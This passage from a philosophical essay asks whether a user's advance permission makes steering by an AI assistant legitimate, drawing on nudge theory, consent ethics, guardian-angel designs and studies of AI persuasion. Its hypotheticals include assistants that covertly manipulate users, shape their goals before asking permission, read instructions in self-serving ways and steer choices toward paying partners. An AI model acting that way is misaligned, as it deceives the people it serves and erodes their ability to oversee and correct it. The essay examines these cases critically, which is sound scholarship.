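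The claim about reversibility weakens too. Alice can switch the assistant off, but Reijula and Hertwig report the critic Riccardo Rebonato's worry that people may be unable in practice to reverse what they can reverse in principle. He suggested that the most effective nudges may also be the hardest to escape. In Hungary, where the law presumes that people will donate their organs unless they register otherwise, 99.97% were presumed donors. If Rebonato is right, a nudge that learns from Alice's responses becomes harder to escape as it improves. Reijula and Hertwig replied that even a self-nudge that is hard to undo doesn't set a well-informed official against a naive chooser. With Alice's assistant, that imbalance in knowledge returns, and it would probably be larger between her and a superior digital mind than between a citizen and an official.

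Their reply to the charge of paternalism is the strongest, because Alice chose the goal herself. But choosing a goal in advance may not be enough to make the steering legitimate. That is a question about consent, and the answer also depends on whether the goal remains her own.

The philosopher Philipp Koralus argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) that personalized nudges make it much harder to hold the nudger to account. He discusses warning labels on sugary drinks, which have little effect on people who struggle with self-control and a larger effect on people who don't, who also dislike the labels. Cass Sunstein, one of the inventors of nudging, has suggested that AI could solve such problems by fitting each nudge to the person. Koralus objects that people can argue about a label because they have all seen it, but if each person gets a different nudge, they have nothing in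 common to complain about.

Koralus is mainly concerned with centrally controlled systems. He doubts that anyone would privately buy an agent that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked, unless they had no other choice. P's case suggests otherwise, since he has spent three years asking for treatment he hates. But the objection about accountability applies to private assistants too. If Alice's assistant frightens her and her neighbour's flatters him, they may compare their experiences without realizing that both assistants serve the same purpose.

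### Two designs for a guardian angel

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes software that would run on top of a person's email, chat, documents and phone. Suppose a user is writing an angry message to a colleague late at night. The software processes the draft, the recipient, their relationship, her calendar and any relevant earlier commitments. Some of its detectors check for common mistakes, such as legal, financial or personal ones. Others check for signs of a "hot state", such as tiredness or hurry, in which she may not be fit to decide.

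The software then chooses how strongly to intervene. It may do nothing, show a small cue that she can expand, ask her a gentle question or give an explicit warning with its reasons. It can optionally alert someone she trusts. It offers to rewrite the message or hold it for later, but she can still send it. Forethought believes every part is feasible, though it expects making the whole system reliable would be a major software project. People won't leave such a system running if it keeps interrupting them for no good reason.

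P's list of warning signs serves a similar purpose, but P wrote it himself after about twenty admissions, whereas Forethought's detectors would come ready-made for common pitfalls. Their mistakes would also do much less harm. If the software wrongly flags its user as overwrought, she loses a few seconds, while a mistake with P's list might lead to an assessment he didn't need.

Forethought wants these tools to inform people and help them act as they want to. It contrasts them with "fallen angels", close relatives that constrain or manipulate people's choices. By that definition, Ulysses's crew were fallen angels, and so is an assistant that follows Alice's earlier instruction to refuse to order her burger. This seems too strict about constraint. Alice can see a refusal, argue with it and get rid of the assistant. Reijula and Hertwig note that open coercion may be less troubling than a nudge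 in that people can more readily detect and contest it. The message about her father leaves every option open and would be much harder for her to object to. If a guardian angel may never constrain her, it has to rely on influence when she ignores its warnings, and the more capable it is, the less she will know how that influence works.

Forethought's guardian angel aims at what the user will endorse later, not at her momentary impulse. Later endorsement seems a good test for an email, since she will probably have the same values tomorrow and be calmer. The test is less safe over years. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice ended up endorsing the diet that her assistant had soothed her into.

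*Guardian Angels*, by the independent writer Gwern (2025), starts from a different worry, that AI systems will get better at deceiving people. Gwern expects to be in his great-aunt's position within a few years. There were so many telephone scams that she no longer trusted herself with calls, so her voicemail was deliberately kept full and everything went through her daughter. She had authorized a more capable person to stand between her and the people who might persuade her.

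Gwern proposes giving each person a language model trained to share her values and act as she would, but with more skill. It would learn from her emails, chats and past work. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it would keep training on her corrections to avoid repeating mistakes. It would also run several versions of itself and ask her when they disagreed about what she would want. Gwern expects the number of questions to fall until she answers only a few hard ones each day. He was planning a first prototype in 2026, trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing.

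Such a model might avoid the conflict between a person and a helper with aims of its own, but it does not resolve the conflict between her two selves. Alice's records contain both her resolutions and her takeaway orders, so a model that predicts her perfectly will predict that she orders the burger. To act like her "but better", the model needs a way to decide which self to improve on, and it cannot get one from her data without a further judgment about which of her wishes count.

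Gwern discusses changing values only briefly, saying that a guardian angel doesn't have to solve value drift in general. It only has to keep its drift from its user "slow and subtle enough to not matter too much within a single human lifetime", and it can ask her when it is unsure what she wants. This works well if the angel's values drift and hers don't, since her answers would expose the gap. But the angel would also screen her messages and choose which questions to ask her. Suppose that over ten years this lowers the value she puts on exercise from 10 to 3. If the angel keeps training on her answers, the value it puts on exercise falls to 3 as well. The two would then agree at every check, and she would be least likely to notice a change that was slow and subtle.

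Two of Gwern's principles concern the user's side of this. A guardian angel should not be designed to guide its user in any way that doesn't come from her, and it should help her develop her ideals and character. The first principle rules out deliberate steering by the designer, but not unintended influence. The second implies that her values should change. When they do, asking her won't show whether she has grown or been steered, because in both cases she would say that her new values are what she wants.

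### Asking instead of nudging

Koralus thinks that nudging is the wrong model for a personal AI. He thinks it should behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a subject but does not try to talk her into an answer. A question can lead someone to change her mind through her own judgment. For example, a student who thinks knowledge is justified true belief may give up that view when her tutor asks about a man who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. The new view is her own, just as it would be if she had thought of the question herself.

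He proposes that a person's judgments should survive an appropriate range of questions, a standard he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning. She may ignore some questions, since asking all of them would leave her paralysed. For example, someone enjoying dinner with friends need not consider whether there is even better company elsewhere.

He gives the example of ordering food in a hurry. Left alone, he would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, as he would after long reflection. The app then displays only a question, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?", and leaves all his options open. He worries that he is missing something and orders what's most popular instead, for a reason he would reject if he thought about it.

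Koralus therefore accepts that questions can be used to manipulate people. He requires that the system itself seek the truth, and adds that its user should own and control it. But he says that even an honest tutor's opinions influence which questions the tutor asks. Students can resist this influence because tutors are not very good at predicting how each question will affect a student. A superior digital mind might know that asking Alice a certain six of fifty fair questions about diet, in a certain order, would make her a vegetarian, and that another six would not. She could examine each question and find nothing wrong with it.

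Questions should also be more useful to a person who has not worked out what she wants than to the runner, who worked it out on Monday. A question on Tuesday may solve her problem by making her give tomorrow's benefit its full weight, but she may also consider it carefully and stay on the sofa. For cases like hers, Koralus recommends something close to self-nudging. He stocks his fridge so that whatever he takes from it in a hurry is something he would have chosen on reflection. Reijula and Hertwig agree with him about the fridge, and both their argument and his would count against an assistant that rearranged it overnight based on what it had learned about his weaknesses.

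### What AI steering can do now

Research on ordinary nudges gives little idea of how effective an AI might be. Koralus cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested two nudges that only AI makes practical. Participants did wall-sits (holding a sitting position against a wall) and crunches every day until they could do no more.

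One group watched a short video before each exercise that showed their own face on a fitter person's body, edited by software. Another group heard encouragement in a copy of their own voice, from a script that the language model GPT-4o wrote using a questionnaire they filled in that day. A control group received only plain instructions. The first study lasted a week and had 28 participants. The second lasted four weeks, dropped the audio and had 31 participants, 18 of them from the first study. The table shows how much more each group improved from the first day than the control group did, in percentage points. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

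| Exercise | Video, end of one week | Audio, end of one week | Video, fourth week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunches | +62* | +24 | +28* |
| Wall-sits | +31 | −47 | +31* |

For someone who did 20 crunches on the first day, a 28-point lead is five or six extra crunches. The audio is the closest thing in the study to a language-model coach, and the results are not good evidence that it helped. Participants found it funny or distracting, and some thought the voice didn't sound like them. But with only nine or ten people in each group, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

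The video group improved faster than the control group for about two weeks and then at the same pace, so the benefit lasted for the four weeks but stopped growing. Participants' interest peaked between the fifth and seventh days, and one of them blamed the repetition. Meanwhile, their wish to be like the person in the video grew steadily. He and colleagues interpret this as people adopting the ideal body as their own standard, and they count it as a success. It may be one, but it also looks more like raising the value of the runner's benefit than like making her run easier, so the nudge may have involved some goal shaping.

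There are several reasons for caution about these results. The control group had no daily video, so watching anyone do the exercise well might have worked as well as watching oneself. Only 15 of the 31 participants were still taking part at the end. Those who stayed in the control group had been more interested from the start than those who left. He and colleagues point out that this should make it harder for the video group to come out ahead, but so few people remained that other differences between the groups could have gone unnoticed. The most important limitation for Alice is that the videos did not adapt to the people watching them. Each person in the second study had four videos, made in advance, and participants asked for weekly changes and for goals that kept up with their progress. The effect of a system that provided these might wear off more slowly, but its user would know less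 about what it would try next.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a series of studies by Hackenburg and colleagues. They had already found that AI changed attitudes more than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters did. To compare it with people who persuade for a living, they recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). A further study compared the AI with professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

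The conversations were in writing, so the canvassers could not use their voices or faces. This makes the comparison less fair to them, but it matters less for predicting what an assistant could do, since an assistant would often work in writing too. A larger limitation is that changing an attitude or winning a donation differs from getting somebody to keep a resolution for months. Participants in the study by He and colleagues grew bored with a nudge within two weeks, and people might also tire of a persuasive assistant. But a person who has asked for help, and whose assistant can draw on years of her messages, may be easier to influence than a stranger.

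To find out how the AI won donations, the researchers asked people to rate their conversation partner on seven persuasion techniques. Four of these were getting someone to plan when and how she will act, telling her what kind of person she is, building up from small commitments to larger ones, and making her imagine regretting it if she does nothing. All four could also persuade a reluctant runner to go out, and a jogger who decides that she is someone who runs in all weathers is using the second on herself. So Alice couldn't tell from the technique alone whether an AI was serving her goals or a charity's.

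These results give some support to Gwern's fear of ending up like his great-aunt. If strangers can use such systems on Alice, she has a stronger reason to want an assistant that screens what reaches her. But the assistant would probably have to be about as good at persuasion as an expert persuader to recognize the expert's methods and answer them in time.

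## Whether advance authorization makes steering legitimate

An assistant that could protect Alice from expert persuaders could also use their techniques on her, and she might ask it to. If it did so unasked, most people would say that the assistant, or the company behind it, had wronged her. The argument that her asking makes the difference runs as follows:

1. A competent adult may permit influences on herself that would otherwise wrong her.
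2. Her permission is valid if it is informed, voluntary and specific.
3. Steering her toward the goals she has stated falls within that permission.
4. So the steering does not wrong her.

Permission often keeps an act from wronging the person who gives it, as when a patient agrees to surgery. But authorized steering can still be bad for the person who agreed to it, as boxing can. It might also wrong somebody else, such as a friend whom the assistant keeps out of Alice's calendar because he always suggests pizza.

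In the case that most favours the argument, Alice's goals haven't changed since she stated them, the AI had no part in forming them, and her earlier permission still counts when she later objects. An AI that shapes her goals raises a separate problem. Not everyone would grant the assumption about permission, as the dispute over precedent autonomy in psychiatry shows.

### How much a person can sign away

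John Stuart Mill thought that adults should be free to do whatever harms nobody else, except sell themselves into slavery. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that we let people dispose of themselves as they like out of respect for their liberty, and that a man who sells himself gives up all later use of it. The usual reason for respecting his choice is therefore missing, and freedom does not require that he be "free not to be free". Mill also doubted that any contract, except perhaps one about money, should leave a person no liberty at all to withdraw. He had already argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that people are poor judges of their own interests when they try to decide irrevocably what will be good for them at some distant time, because they have no experience of it to go on.

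Alice's instruction about fast food is far from slavery because it takes away very little of her liberty. But a permission becomes more like a slave's contract as it covers more of her life, lasts longer or becomes harder to revoke. If she let a superior digital mind steer everything she did, with no way out, she would have done most of what Mill objected to, even if she never felt constrained. Her position might be worse than a slave's in one respect, since a slave at least knows what his master is making him do.

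The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald, who wrote about precedent autonomy) drew a more permissive lesson from the same example. In his essay *Paternalism* (1972), he noted that Mill's reason for refusing to enforce the sale is to protect the man's future freedom. If that is a good reason to interfere with someone's choice, there may be other good reasons too. Dworkin argued that rational people would agree in advance to some interference, as insurance against their own ignorance and weakness of will. One of his examples is a man who knows he breaks his resolutions under temptation and asks a friend to refuse his later requests. Dworkin wanted strict limits on such powers when a government holds them. The government would have to prove that the danger was real and use the method that restricted liberty least among those that would work.

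Alice's instruction to refuse her orders is almost exactly what Dworkin's man asks of his friend. But the friend refuses openly and doesn't affect the man's judgment. Steering may affect Alice's judgment, and she needs that judgment to notice when the assistant goes too far. So the first premise seems true of most influences she might want to permit, including some that affect how she thinks, but not of one that would leave her unable to tell whether the assistant was following its instructions.

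### Agreeing to what she won't notice

A smoker hires a hypnotist. He tells her that he will plant a suggestion that cigarettes taste of burnt rubber, and that she will forget the session. Hypnosis probably works much less well than people imagine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, but suppose this hypnotist succeeds as hypnotists do in films. A week later she lights a cigarette, finds it disgusting and puts it out without knowing why.

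She doesn't notice the influence while it is working, but she knew the relevant facts when she agreed to it. A patient under general anaesthetic doesn't notice the incision either. Informed consent requires knowledge at the time of consenting, so she can consent to a method that works only if she doesn't notice it.

A method that fails when somebody describes it is harder to defend. If the hypnotist says his technique works only on people who don't know what it is, the smoker can still decide to trust him, but she can't give informed consent to the technique. Much of the steering Alice might ask for falls between these two cases. She can know that the assistant will sometimes compare her with her neighbours to get her to cook, without knowing that Thursday's remark about the neighbours was an example.

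She could even give informed consent to being lied to, but she would then lose the assistant as a source of information. Once she has told it that it may exaggerate risks, she has reason to discount every risk it reports. If she discounts them all by a third, it must overstate a risk by half for her to believe the true figure. An assistant that predicts her well could make that adjustment, but she still could not use its reports to find anything out.

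Psychiatry has a real practice that resembles the hypnotist's, called covert medication. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* (Latha, 2010) defines it as hiding a drug in food or drink so that the patient doesn't detect it, and applies the term only to people who can't consent to treatment. In one of the paper's cases, a mother puts antipsychotic medication in the tea of her son, who has schizophrenia. Supporters consider covert medication much less intrusive than holding a patient down and injecting him, while critics call it a breach of trust.

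Singh (2008), in *Covert Treatment in Psychiatry*, tried to answer that criticism with an advance directive for himself. Singh, a psychiatrist who has treated patients covertly, consents to the same treatment if he ever becomes psychotic, loses insight into his illness, refuses treatment and is suicidal, violent or otherwise a serious problem to those around him. The directive applies only if his psychiatrist considers covert treatment the only viable option, and only until he can understand his illness and consent for himself.

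Few people could be better informed about what they were agreeing to, and the directive does weaken the charge of betrayal. Other objections on Latha's list still apply. A patient who doesn't know he is taking a drug can't tell that it is causing his side effects, and he may take something else that interferes with it. He may also conclude that he got better on his own, and so refuse treatment the next time.

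Alice faces that last danger too. After a month of good dinners that she thinks she chose unaided, she might decide that she no longer needs help, or set herself a much harder goal. The assistant could prevent this by telling her afterwards what it did. Singh also has a stronger case for secrecy than Alice does, because he would permit it only when nobody could usefully ask him what he wanted. Alice is competent every evening, so the assistant can ask her.

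A person who authorizes a superior digital mind to steer her could not understand its methods. A patient who agrees to an operation she doesn't understand can rely on past results, but this person could not if the AI kept inventing new methods. She would do better to learn what it must not do. She can understand an instruction never to tell her anything false, even if she can't follow how it chooses which true things to tell her. Her consent is then informed about the limits of the steering, but not about how the steering works within them, so the broader the limits are, the less her informed consent covers.

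### When the assistant asks for permission

Even if the assistant proposed the arrangement, that alone does not make Alice's agreement involuntary, since doctors propose treatments all the time. But whoever makes a proposal chooses its wording. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) imagines a surgeon who wants a patient with throat cancer to accept an operation and suspects that he will give too much weight to the difficult recovery. She can say that four in five such patients are free of cancer for at least five years, or that one in five continue to have it. She expects the first description to make him more likely to agree.

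Defenders of nudges often reply that a doctor has to describe an operation somehow. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why that doesn't justify every description. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He sees a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes. Jones can't excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, an assistant can't justify choosing the wording most likely to get Alice to say yes by pointing out that it had to use some wording.

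Two versions of Alice's story suggest that we can't judge whether her consent was voluntary just by asking if she knew about the influence and could easily have resisted it. These may even be the wrong questions. In one version, Alice has left some blood test results unopened for a week. The assistant knows that she opens whatever is at the top of her inbox after her first coffee, so it puts the results there. She reads them, thinks about them for two days and asks for help with her diet. She never noticed what the assistant did and might not have been able to resist it. Still, she gave her permission because of the results, and it seems valid.

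In the other version, the assistant waits until eleven at night, when Alice is tired and ashamed of what she has just eaten, and offers to take over her dinners if she taps a button. She recognizes the tactic, because the assistant has tried it before, and she could easily say no, but she taps the button. The influence was open and weak, but the permission seems much less secure, because the assistant picked a moment of weakness to gain a power over her. The philosopher David Owens has argued that consent is invalid if someone gets it by wronging the person who gives it. If he is right, the validity of Alice's permission depends partly on how the assistant behaved, and she can't establish that by examining her own state of mind.

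The two versions become harder to tell apart as the assistant gets better at prediction. If it is nearly certain that the blood test results will lead Alice to ask for its help, showing them to her is also a way of getting her permission. Its reason for showing them is then what matters. If it would still have put them at the top of the inbox after predicting that they would make her turn it down, it was helping her decide. Alice can't easily find this out, so it would be safer for someone other than the assistant to explain the arrangement and ask for her agreement.

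### What the words cover

When Alice tells her assistant "Refuse my fast-food orders this month", she specifies what it should do, which orders it applies to and when it ends. She can picture almost every evening on which it would apply, including the ones when she will be annoyed. "Make me healthier by any means" specifies only a result, and would let the assistant frighten her every night or hint that her friends find her dull so that she stops going out for pizza with them. She would probably reject both methods if it asked. Requesting the result doesn't mean she has agreed to them, just as a patient who tells her surgeon to remove a tumour hasn't agreed to lose her voice.

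People can say "by any means" to a friend without causing disasters because the friend has fairly few means, and both people know roughly what they are. A superior digital mind would have many means that had never occurred to Alice, so the same words would permit much more. Her instruction would also become less specific as the mind became more capable, even if the wording stayed the same.

But if she listed every permitted action and every exception, her commitment device would be as rigid as the penalty the runner incurred for staying in during a storm. She wanted a capable helper because it could recognize a good excuse. A reasonable compromise is for her to approve the kinds of methods and let the assistant decide how to use them, as a patient agrees to an anaesthetic and lets the anaesthetist adjust the dose. The assistant would have to ask her before using a new kind of method.

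Even then, steering toward a stated goal can fall outside her permission. Alice said she wanted to be healthier, but she didn't say she also wanted to keep her friends because that seemed too obvious to mention. An assistant that made her healthier and lonelier would advance her stated goal but harm an unstated one. The third premise is therefore true only if the assistant keeps to means she has permitted and gives her other goals roughly the weight she would give them.

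### Whether consent changes the act or only excuses it

Valid consent might mean that the assistant isn't manipulating Alice at all, or it might only make the manipulation permissible. The difference matters when an open method and a hidden one would work equally well. If consent only makes manipulation permissible, the assistant still has a reason to choose the open method.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This seems right on balance, but it also seems that he should have used an honest method if he could have found one. Tonya had not asked for his help, and the political theorist Martin Wilkinson thinks consent matters. He says that people who agree to a nudge may still be manipulated, but that this doesn't violate their autonomy and may not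 be even slightly wrong. He gives the example of his own pension scheme, which he took eight years of employment to join. He would have been glad if his employer had enrolled him automatically.

Automatic enrolment is an easy case because he could have seen the contributions on his payslip. For less visible influences, the answer depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

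| What makes an influence manipulative | What Alice's permission changes |
|---|---|
| It is hidden from her | Little, unless she can find out what the assistant is doing |
| It gives her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion | Nothing, since exaggerated fear is still exaggerated |
| It puts pressure on her, short of coercion | The pressure remains, but she chose it |
| It uses her power of choice for another's ends | A great deal, if the assistant has no other ends |
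| It breaks the terms of a relationship | Almost everything, since she has changed the terms |

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, among others, hold that manipulation is hidden influence (*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, 2019). They count an influence as hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her decision. If Alice can ask whether a message was meant to steer her and get an honest answer she understands, the message's influence isn't hidden. If she can't understand the answer, the influence is hidden, even if she knows in general that the assistant steers her. A superior digital mind's subtler methods would then count as manipulation whether or not she had permitted them. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation can be justified when it does enough good, and Nys and Engelen argue in *Judging Nudging* (2017) that it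 can be justified when it preserves a person's autonomy. On both views, her permission would at most excuse the steering.

The philosopher Robert Noggle has suggested that all manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Tricks give the person a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgment. Oddly, this implies that if Alice still thinks at dinner time that she ought to cook, nagging her into cooking would not be manipulation, even if she had never asked for it, because it would prevent the mistake of ordering the burger. Her request would only be evidence of what she thinks best. Exaggerating a risk to frighten her would still be manipulation, even though it leads to the same dinner, because it would replace one mistake with another.

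Massimo Renzo objects to manipulation even when it serves the person's own goals. He argues that the manipulator still imposes an end on her, that she achieve her goal, and so doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This is a good criticism of Irving but a weaker one of Alice's assistant, because Alice did decide how to pursue her goal and chose to have help. So consent can settle whose ends the steering serves and what she and the assistant owe each other. But it can't make a false belief true or an excessive fear reasonable, and that seems enough to give an open and honest method some priority even after she has agreed to one that isn't.

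Parmer describes a danger that remains even when nobody deceives Alice or interferes with her reasoning. A grocer puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough. They reason well by their own standards, and the grocer relies on this to sell them the worse snack. His plan works best on people who have no wish to resist, because their own reasoning leads them to the choice he wants.

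An assistant could do the same while keeping every promise it made about Alice's health. Suppose twenty dinners would suit her goal equally well tonight, and the company behind the assistant earns a commission on three of them, which the assistant lists first. She chooses the first dinner she likes, eats healthily and has no complaint. But she asked for help with her diet, and did not agree to let the assistant decide which restaurant gets her money. Most goals leave choices like this open, and she couldn't tell from her health that someone else was making them. The third premise should therefore say that her permission covers steering toward her stated goals only if the steering serves nobody else's goals along the way. She could agree to the commissions as well, if the company told her about them.

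Michael Klenk thinks that a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. This doesn't require an intention to mislead, so software might manipulate people even if it has no intentions. One could also blame designers who took too little care over the methods their system would discover. Alice's permission matters in either case, because the company that deployed the assistant can wrong her even if the assistant can't.

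### Authority without consent

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that one party normally has legitimate authority over a person if she is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by weighing those reasons herself. For example, a patient might finish a course of antibiotics because her doctor told her to, without deciding each morning whether she feels well enough to stop. On Raz's account, the doctor has authority because following the doctor's instructions helps the patient, even if the patient never promised to obey.

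Advance authorization looks like a better foundation for steering by a superior digital mind, since such a mind could presumably help Alice a great deal. Suppose she eats alone on 24 evenings in a month and with friends on 6. A good decision accounts for everything that matters to her, including health, company and pleasure.

| Who decides | Good decisions when alone (of 24) | Good decisions with friends (of 6) | Total (of 30) |
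|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| The assistant | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| The assistant when she is alone, otherwise Alice | 22 | 5 | 27 |

The assistant decides better than Alice overall, but she does best if she follows it only when she eats alone. This fits Raz's account, in which authority can be legitimate over some matters and not others. He also thought that on some questions, deciding for yourself matters more than deciding well. Many people would put the choice of a husband in that group, and perhaps the choice of how much to care about health.

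The table also depends on somebody being able to count the good decisions. In later work, Raz held that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over them. If Alice's only reason for believing that the assistant decides better is that it told her so, her belief isn't reliable, even if it is true. Greater competence makes a reliable belief harder to form, because an assistant that is better at choosing her dinners may also be better at convincing her that it chose well.

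An assistant can also be good at prediction and persuasion without being good at serving the user's reasons. A confidence trickster, for example, may know a widow's mind better than she does. Raz's condition concerns how well the user ends up acting on her reasons, so it depends on how the assistant uses its abilities.

Finally, his account applies to directives. If the assistant tells Alice not to order the burger, she can recognize this as an instruction and follow it because she trusts the source. But she isn't following an authority if the assistant chooses the moment and wording that will make her lose interest in the burger, because it hasn't told her to do anything. Raz criticized this kind of influence, writing that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". His theory could therefore more easily support an assistant that gives Alice orders than one that steers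 her gently, though most designers of nudges would expect the opposite.

By consenting, she can decide how much control to give up, and the AI's superior competence doesn't entitle it to decide that for her. But Raz's condition also requires that the arrangement help her, and her consent can't make that true. An arrangement that had her consent and met Raz's condition would be much easier to defend than one that satisfied only one of these requirements.

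### The God Machine, by choice

Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a computer with far more power than Alice's assistant in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*. The God Machine predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to do something morally atrocious, as Persson and Savulescu (2016) describe it in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it removes. They add that the law already denies people the freedom to commit serious crimes, in a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*.

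The law usually works by threatening punishment, and a person can still decide to break it. In *Moral Blindness*, John Harris asks whether anything can count as a moral enhancement if it denies people the choice to try to be good. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* raises the separate difficulty that, on one definition, an intervention morally enhances someone only if it can be expected to give her better motives. Restricting what she can do might leave her motives as bad as before.

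Where connecting to the machine is voluntary, a man with a violent temper who is terrified of killing someone might ask to be connected. His permission largely meets the standards of consent, because he asked for the connection himself and knows which decisions the machine will prevent, and those decisions are few and easy to name. Harris's worry loses some of its force here, since by connecting himself the man has chosen to try to be good, though he made that choice only once. The machine may also leave his motives alone, which counts in its favour because he asked for help with his actions, not for a different character.

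The defence based on victims does not apply to Alice. The man's potential victims give other people a reason to want him connected, whatever he prefers. Nobody but Alice suffers much from her burger, so the case for stopping her from ordering it has to rest on her permission and her own good.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection in *Better living through chemistry* applies even to the man with the temper. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not living under somebody else's power. A slave with a kind master who never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The God Machine could likewise make people unfree while hardly ever intervening. Sparrow admits that something like it might still be justified overall, but he expects people who control such technology to use it for ill more often than for good.

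The man's choice to connect answers only part of this. He has agreed to a rule about atrocious acts, but a machine that can prevent him from deciding to commit them can presumably prevent other decisions, and his agreement doesn't limit what it can do. If he could disconnect himself, he would have some power over the machine, but he could also disconnect in a rage, just when he needed it. Alice's assistant is far less powerful, but she has the same problem on a smaller scale whenever the assistant can do more than she has permitted. Her problem is easier to solve, because she can let the assistant refuse an order without giving it access to her bank account and messages.

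### A permission that works

On 30 September, Alice sits down with a friend and writes instructions for her AI assistant. Until the end of October, it must refuse any fast food she orders for delivery, unless she is ill or has guests. It may choose when to remind her of her plan and how to word the reminders. It must not tell her anything false, mention her father's heart attack or favour a restaurant that pays it. It must also keep a record she can understand, for her to read in November.

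When the AI refuses her on a wet Thursday, she may be furious, but she can't fairly complain that it has meddled in her life, because it is doing what she asked. She could complain if it gave in, because when it accepted her instructions, it, or the company that offers it, took on a duty to follow them as well as gaining her permission. If it mentions her father, which her written limits rule out, she can object even if the message worked and she is glad of the dinner. Without those limits, she could only have said that she didn't like the message.

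Her permission also settles how the assistant should trade pleasure against health for a month. No amount of predictive skill could settle this, because many trade-offs are reasonable and the choice among them rests on her preference. Her permission doesn't guarantee that the plan will go well. If the refusals lead her to eat biscuits instead, the assistant has not wronged her, but it hasn't helped her either, and she should change the plan. She is in a good position to notice this in November, because she still wants what she wanted in September.

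## When the AI can change the goals it serves

Alice could judge October's dinners in November because her goals had stayed the same. Suppose instead that in August the assistant had begun putting articles about endurance runners at the top of her morning reading. By September she badly wants to run a marathon, and she asks the assistant to get her out of bed at five every day to train. In October it does, and she hates it. The company behind the assistant can truthfully tell any critic that she authorized steering toward her own goal. It could say the same if the articles had been about monasteries and she had asked the assistant to keep her off the telephone, or about expensive watches and she had asked it to make her save for one.

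Her permission was supposed to separate steering that wrongs her from steering that doesn't. It can do this only if there are outcomes she would not have authorized. If the assistant could get her to want any outcome and ask for help reaching it, she would have authorized steering toward her goal whatever happened. Her permission would then be no evidence that the assistant had respected her wishes, because the assistant would have created them.

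No existing system has that much power over anybody, and even a superior digital mind might not. So the circularity is a matter of degree. The more outcomes an AI could get Alice to authorize, the less her authorization counts in favour of any one of them. Influence alone doesn't invalidate her authorization, since parents and friends have shaped most of what she wants.

In the marathon case, the assistant shapes Alice's goal before she authorizes anything. It could also shift her goals during the arrangement, as when it soothes her health worries until she is content to eat badly. Or it could leave her goals alone but interpret her words to suit itself. "Healthier" might mean a lower weight, fewer days of illness or a higher step count, and an assistant that gets credit for success has a reason to pick whichever is easiest to improve.

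Self-serving interpretation is the easiest of these to catch, because Alice still knows what she meant and can say she didn't mean a step count. If the assistant shifted her goals in October, she can at least compare them with the instructions she wrote in September. That comparison won't help if the assistant had already shaped her goals in August, because the September instructions reflect its influence and rereading them will only reassure her.

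### A model in which wants can change

Many methods of training AI systems assume that a person has one fixed set of preferences, which the system learns and then satisfies. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their model, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has these parts:

- a state *s*, which is the world outside the person's head, such as what is in Alice's fridge;
- an evaluating self θ, which is everything about her that affects how she would rate the AI's behaviour, including her preferences, beliefs and mood;
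- an action *a* that the AI takes;
- a rule *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which gives the chance that the action leads to a new state *s*′ and a new self θ′;
- a reward *R*θ(*s*, *a*), which is the score that self θ would give to the action in that state.

In the ordinary version of such a model, the AI's actions change only the state, and there is a single reward. Here, an action can also change the person, and two versions of her can score the same action differently. The model doesn't specify which version's score counts, so somebody has to decide that before anyone can say which behaviour is best.

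Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he goes back to being his ordinary self. The two Bobs give these scores:

| Who is judging | The AI does nothing | The AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | +100 |

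Each Bob's preference also covers times when he has become the other Bob. Ordinary Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he comes to crave it. Conspiracist Bob wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he loses interest.

One way to decide between them is to let whichever Bob exists at each step score it, then add up the scores. This total is called real-time reward, the sum of *R*θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) over all steps *t*. It sounds fair because each moment is judged by the Bob who lives through it. Ordinary Bob gives the first exposure −100, and conspiracist Bob gives every later one +100.

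| Number of steps | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

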